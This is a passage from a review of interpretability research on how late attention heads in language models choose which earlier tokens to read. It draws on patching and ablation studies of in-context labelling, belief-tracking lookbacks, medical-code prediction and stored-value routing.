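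For the third change, two heads in layers 22 and 23 write the class of the new sentence at the arrow. Patching those two heads alone lowered the margin by 0.53. When Gao and Gao repeated the patch but held the queries of all heads in layers 24 to 35, the last third of the model, at their original values, the effect shrank to 0.04, so nearly all of it depended on those queries changing.

Only the first change has the effect expected from the single-head version. The heads are largely the same throughout, so the result depends on which part of the prompt differs, which is consistent with the template argument.

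### Whether to read at all

Readers must also attend to some token when there is nothing useful to copy. When no label in the prompt occurs twice, the strongest readers in Qwen3-4B attend mostly to the first token, and the model usually gives no label. An earlier signal at the arrow registers whether any label has repeated and changes this behavior.

Gao and Gao describe a reader's choice with the softmax. Suppose a prompt has N labels, of which n match the class of the new sentence. Set the score of a non-matching label to 0, and let L be the score of a matching label and F the score of the first token. If all other tokens together contribute R to the sum, the attention on the matching labels is

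m = n e^L / (n e^L + (N − n) + R + e^F)

Suppose a head attends to the first token and twelve labels, six of which match. Each matching label has a score of L = 1, each other label has a score of R = 0, and the first token has a score F with e^F = 20. The matching labels then get 39% of the attention. If F falls by 2, they get 65%, even though the labels' own scores have not changed.

Adding the repeat signal to prompts without repeated labels lowered the first token's score relative to the matching labels by 1.75, 3.25 and 3.65 in three strong readers. It widened the gap between matching and other labels by less than 0.5. The signal therefore mainly affects whether these heads read a label, and has a smaller effect on which label they read.

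This is a good example of the split version, because earlier heads set a state and later heads respond to it. The later heads receive this state at least partly through their queries. Removing the signal only from the queries of twenty readers eliminated between a quarter and a third of its effect on the margin, while removing a random direction from the same queries did not reduce the effect. Gao and Gao have not identified the routes that carry the rest of the effect.

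The formula follows from the definition of the softmax, so the test is whether one set of constants per head works across prompts. In prompts with twelve examples, the formula with these constants matched the measured attention to within 0.1 for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen3-4B. The same constants predicted attention fairly well when each class had a single example, with a median error of 0.07, but failed with eighteen examples, where the median error was 0.15. Each head seems to give matching labels a roughly fixed share of its attention, so extra matching labels split that share rather than increase it.

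### Pointers, addresses and payloads

When a question follows a story, a late head may have to find its source using information that appears only at the end. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. They then asked the model what one character believes a container holds.

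One proposed explanation for how a model answers a question about the drinks in a story is a mechanism called a lookback. The token of each drink holds an address, which encodes the drink's place in the story, and a payload, which is the drink itself. The last token of the prompt holds a pointer to one of the addresses. A head forms its query from the pointer and its keys from the addresses, and reads the payload of the matching token through its values.

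In the main test, the recipient story mentions beer first and coffee second, and the right answer is "coffee". The donor story has other drinks, and its answer is "tea", the first drink it mentions. Prakash and colleagues copied the whole residual stream at the last token from the donor to the recipient, one layer at a time:

| Layer of the patch | Recipient's answer | What the patch transferred |
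|---|---|---|
| 34 to 52 | beer | a pointer to the first drink |
| after 56 | tea | the donor's drink |

"Beer" is not the right answer to either prompt. The patch changed only the last token and left the drinks' keys and values unchanged. To produce "beer", later heads had to attend to a different drink in the recipient's story, so the pointer worked through their queries.

The selection takes place between layers 52 and 56, around the start of the last third of the model. The results come from 80 stories that the model answered correctly. Prakash and colleagues also patched small parts of the residual stream, which they had trained to produce the predicted answer. Patching the whole stream gave the same result, so the finding doesn't depend on the training, which can exaggerate an effect.

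An earlier lookback uses the character and container in the question to retrieve the place of the right drink, and this payload becomes the pointer for the later lookback. The same information would therefore appear as content arriving through values in a test of only the earlier lookback, and as a query that redirects attention in a test of the later one.

### Blocking the text that a head reads

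Freezing an attention pattern preserves whatever a head was reading. In *Characterize Then Distill*, Saha Roy (2026) ran the opposite test, blocking heads from attending to the text they seemed to rely on. Qwen3-14B received a hospital discharge summary and a list of 5,651 diagnosis codes, reasoned in text, and then wrote codes such as N18.9. The first letter of a code indicates a broad clinical area, and the model chooses it in a single token.

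Eight of the model's 1,600 heads account for much of this choice. Replacing their outputs with averages removed 62% of the model's preference for the letter it had written. Inserting these heads' outputs while the model processed another patient's summary restored 67% of the preference. Both interventions had almost no effect when applied to random heads.

Saha Roy names the heads after the text they attend to. The region readers, led by heads 26.36 and 28.21, put up to 47% of their attention on the lines of the code list that begin with the chosen letter. The prose readers, led by head 39.38, put 73% to 84% on the model's own reasoning. Head 30.11, which matters when the model chooses between two similar codes, puts 33% of its attention on earlier mentions of the rejected or previously listed code.

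When Saha Roy blocked head 28.21 from attending to the lines it normally reads, 70% of its effect on the choice disappeared. Blocking head 30.11 from attending to the similar code removed all of its effect. Blocking either head from attending to other, comparable text removed none of its effect.

This is better evidence than the attention patterns alone, but it doesn't separate the effect of where the head attends from the effect of what it reads there. A head that can't attend to a token also loses that token's value. Forcing the head to read another part of the list would be more informative. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses this kind of intervention, making selected heads put all their attention on a single token.

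The layout of the list still gives a reason to think that the region readers make the selection. Every line in a region begins with the same letter, so a head can get the answer by reading any of them, but its query must already favour the right region. Saha Roy swapped in the residual stream from another patient's summary, one layer at a time, and found that the position where the letter is written contains the choice only from layer 24 onwards. The two leading region readers are in layers 26 and 28, so they may mainly strengthen a preference that the model has just formed.

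The model scored low on the task, with an F1 of 0.168 on a scale from 0 to 1, so these results describe how it chooses codes, whether or not those codes are correct.

### From the readers to the logits

If late heads act on the logits directly, holding the layers above them fixed should make little difference to the effect of patching them. Gao and Gao tested this by replacing the outputs of twenty readers with those from a donor prompt in which one sentence belonged to the other class. In Qwen3-4B, the patch carried about 60% of the difference between the prompts. They repeated the patch while holding the inputs of all heads in the last six layers at their original values, and then held the inputs of those layers' perceptrons as well.

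| Route of the readers' effect | Rare words as labels | Symbols as labels |
|---|---|---|
| whole effect on the margin | 1.08 | 0.54 |
| through heads in layers 30 to 35 | 0.27 (25%) | 0.19 (35%) |
| through perceptrons in layers 30 to 35 | 0.42 (39%) | 0.16 (30%) |
| the rest | 0.39 (36%) | 0.19 (35%) |

Gao and Gao summarise the split as a quarter to a third through late heads, about forty percent through late perceptrons, and the remaining third directly to the logits. The perceptron figure fits the rare words better than the symbols. The split depends on the order of the tests, because a route that runs through both a late head and a late perceptron counts towards the heads. The "direct" third may not be entirely direct, because other components between the readers and layer 30 could still respond.

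SmolLM3-3B gave similar shares with rare words, at 36%, 27% and 37%. In Llama-3.2-3B, holding the late layers fixed did not reduce the effect. Its readers extend from layer 14 to layer 27 of 28, so there may be fewer layers left in which other heads can pass on the readers' output. The effect was thus direct, as predicted, in one of the three models, and about a third of it was direct in the other two.

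Direct logit attribution credits different heads. The margin in Qwen3-4B averaged 0.68 on prompts with twelve examples. Heads in layers 30 to 35, which Gao and Gao call copiers, contributed 0.66 directly, while all the heads in layers 21 to 29 together contributed 0.14. Someone who looked only at direct contributions would conclude that the copiers produce the answer and largely overlook the readers that supply them.

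The role of the late perceptrons is less clear, because they appear to support the change in some prompts and counteract it in others. In the patching experiment, they passed on 30% to 39% of the readers' effect. In the direct attribution, on a different set of prompts, they contributed −0.11 and counteracted the change when the class was reversed. Holding them fixed also increased the effect of the two heads that encode the new sentence from 0.53 to 0.66.

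### Populations and brakes

The number of heads involved is also evidence against the single-head version. Removing any one reader from Qwen3-4B lowered the margin by at most 0.09, but removing twenty together lowered it by 0.74. No head directly contributes more than 0.2 to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 requires at least seven heads.

Limited output from each head is only part of the reason. Doubling the output of three readers raised the margin by 0.40 with rare words. But removing the other seventeen lowered the margin by 0.89, and when Gao and Gao then multiplied the three readers' output by four, the margin was still 0.46 below normal. Multiplying it by eight left the margin even lower. The other readers must therefore carry information that these three lack.

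Not all the late heads support the answer. Gao and Gao found twenty-four heads in layers 22 to 34 that write against the most recent label, and named them brakes. Removing them raised the margin by 1.39, compared with 0.22 for random heads. The brakes seem to correct a bias in the readers, which attend more strongly to recent labels than to earlier ones. Without the brakes, the model tends to prefer the last label. They resemble copy-suppression heads in writing against a label.

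The same two groups appear in Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Gao and Gao counted the heads whose removal had a clear effect by itself. In order of model size, they found 70, 48, 89 and 103 readers, and 13, 13, 56 and 32 brakes. The largest single reader accounted for 22% of the margin in the smallest model and 15% in the largest. Gao and Gao tested sentence labelling with short prompts, mostly with two classes, and do not claim that their findings extend further.

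### Heads that write one of two stored values

Steele, Wen and Han (2026) also separate the choice of source from the content in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*. Their prompts give an object two colours, as in "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." They conclude that each colour sits in a "value slot" and that a separate signal, the router, determines which slot the model reads.

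A small subspace of the residual stream was trained with distributed alignment search to control the router. In Qwen2.5-3B, four dimensions were enough to switch the colour in every test case, while a random direction switched it in 58%. A subspace trained on one kind of context, such as hypotheticals, also largely worked on others, such as beliefs and the past. On a scale where 0 is the effect of a random subspace and 1 is the effect on the original kind of context, transfer scored between 0.71 and 0.89 in three models.

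According to direct logit attribution, a few heads write the colours to the output. They are in layers 31 to 33 of 36 in Qwen2.5-3B, layers 19 to 21 of 22 in Falcon3-3B, and layers 16 to 20 of 32 in Pythia-2.8B, just past the middle. None of the eight heads that contributed most to the painting's colour were among the eight that contributed most to the real colour. The model may therefore switch between groups of heads instead of redirecting the attention of one group.

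The evidence linking the router to these heads is weak in Qwen2.5-3B. Steele and colleagues patched the subspace at layer 34, after the heads in layers 31 to 33, so the patch could not have worked through them. With so few layers left, the residual stream may already contain the chosen colour, and the patch may change the answer itself. In Falcon3-3B, they patched at layer 13, early enough that the router could affect the late heads. Attribution still shows only what those heads write, not how they select it.

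In the same models, changing the reported answer did not always change inferences that depended on the same value. Steele and colleagues added a rule that sent blue and green objects to Anna and the others to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, a subspace trained on the reported colour changed that colour in every case but never changed the recipient. Another subspace changed the recipient in every case and the colour in 32%. The component that reports a stored value therefore need not be the one that supplies it for an inference. The two were less separate in Falcon3-3B, where the colour subspace also changed the recipient in 49% of cases.

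### From processing the request to forming the prediction

The picture also implies that models shift with depth from working out what the prompt asks to producing the next token. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2025) looked for this shift in 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. Each of their 15 tasks combines a context with a request, such as a story and a question about the city where it takes place.

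They copied the residual stream at the last token from one prompt (the donor) into another (the recipient) that had a different story and a different question. In Pythia-2.8B, which has 32 layers, patching before layer 13 changed nothing. Patching around layers 15 and 16 made the model answer the donor's question about the recipient's story, and patching after layer 27 made it give the donor's answer. In 98 of the 106 combinations of model and task that they tested, patching at some layer had the same effect as at layers 15 and 16 in Pythia-2.8B. They had excluded combinations in which the model got fewer than 70% of the answers right.

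The patch might put the late layers in an unnatural state. To check this, Variengien and Winsor compared the patched model with the same model given the recipient's story and the donor's question as ordinary text. The attention patterns and direct effects of the late components differed by less than 12%, so the late layers seem to process a patched request much as they do a real one.

This supports the split version at the level of whole layers. Middle layers set the request, and later layers use it to find the answer in the context. But it is evidence against the idea that late heads only pass on content, because the request changes what they retrieve. In Pythia-2.8B, retrieval continues well into the last third of the model, as it did in the visual pointer task.

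The individual heads were less consistent than the layers. Variengien and Winsor found a family of heads in Pythia-2.8B that retrieved the city's name only when it was a particular city, such as Cusco. Different heads retrieved the names of other cities. A head that looks like a general reader on one set of prompts may therefore handle only a few answers.

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, place the change later and find less reading from earlier tokens after it. They gave three models with seven or eight billion parameters prompts such as "Two months from March is" and added vectors to the residual stream to shift either the starting month, at its own token, or the predicted month, at the last token. Shifting the starting month affected the answer mainly in the first two thirds of the layers, while shifting the predicted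 month did so mainly in the last third.

Part of this result is unavoidable because the final state of the last token determines the logits, so pushing it towards another month must eventually change the answer. The informative parts are that the same push did little in earlier layers, and that changing the starting month in late layers had little effect. The second finding suggests that the heads have finished reading the starting month's token by then.

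They also found that in the late layers, changing the direction of the last token's vector while preserving its length altered the answer, but changing only its length did not. This makes sense because scaling the final vector scales all the logits by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged.

The months task needs two words from the prompt and a calculation, while most of Variengien and Winsor's tasks need a search through a longer context. This may be why reading ends at different depths in the two studies, although they also used different models. Neither study patched heads or channels separately in its main experiments, so the depth at which late heads stop selecting is known only roughly.

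### Where late heads still choose their source

The single-head version works best when the relevant source stays the same and its content changes, as when "foo" and "bar" trade places. Heads very close to the output may also nearly fit this version, because few components can process their output. Head 39.38 in Qwen3-14B is in the last layer, so its output can reach only that layer's perceptron and the logits. It mostly reads the model's own reasoning, which sometimes settles the choice in advance. In 36% of cases, Saha Roy got the model to name the correct letter from the reasoning alone, a median of seven tokens before it wrote the letter.

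Even there, the late heads do more than repeat an earlier decision. Other heads, mostly in layers 12 to 23, make the letter available during the reasoning. When Saha Roy forced the model to name a code early, disabling sixteen of these heads over the preceding tokens reversed the answer. When the original reasoning text stayed in place and the model wrote the code at its normal position, its preference for the letter fell only 23% as much as in the forced case. The late heads could probably still use the words of the reasoning, even without the state that the earlier heads had prepared.

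In ordinary text, too, a head may have to select among several earlier occurrences of a word. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, examined all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages from four novels and identified thirteen, all in layers 15 to 22 of 32, that consistently read from an earlier occurrence of the current word. Copying the token that followed the occurrence a head selected predicted the model's next token better than any rule based on the text alone, such as using the latest occurrence. The best of those rules achieved a little over half the gain that the heads' selections did.

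The heads also did more than find the longest matching phrase, a rule that selected the same occurrence as the heads about half the time. When the two disagreed and the heads were right, the occurrence the heads selected usually shared no preceding word with the current text. The queries and keys must therefore reflect more than the last few words. Oskin's comparison is predictive and involves no patching, and most of these heads are in the middle of the model rather than its last third.

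His survey found no sign that heads attend less to the context in the late layers. In every group of layers, content words at least 65 tokens back received 18% to 19% of the attention that heads didn't put on default tokens. Attention weights don't show that the model needs what those heads read, but at these levels late heads have plenty of opportunity to select information from the context.

The single-head version holds up better if "late" means only the last few layers, because many of the heads that choose a source in these studies lie between the middle and the last quarter of the model. The copiers in Qwen3-4B then become its best candidates. Even they do some selecting, since holding their queries fixed removed a further 0.10 of the class signal's 0.53 effect. Gao and Gao held the copiers' inputs as a whole when they traced the readers' output, so it is still unknown whether that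 output enters the copiers mainly through their queries, keys or values.
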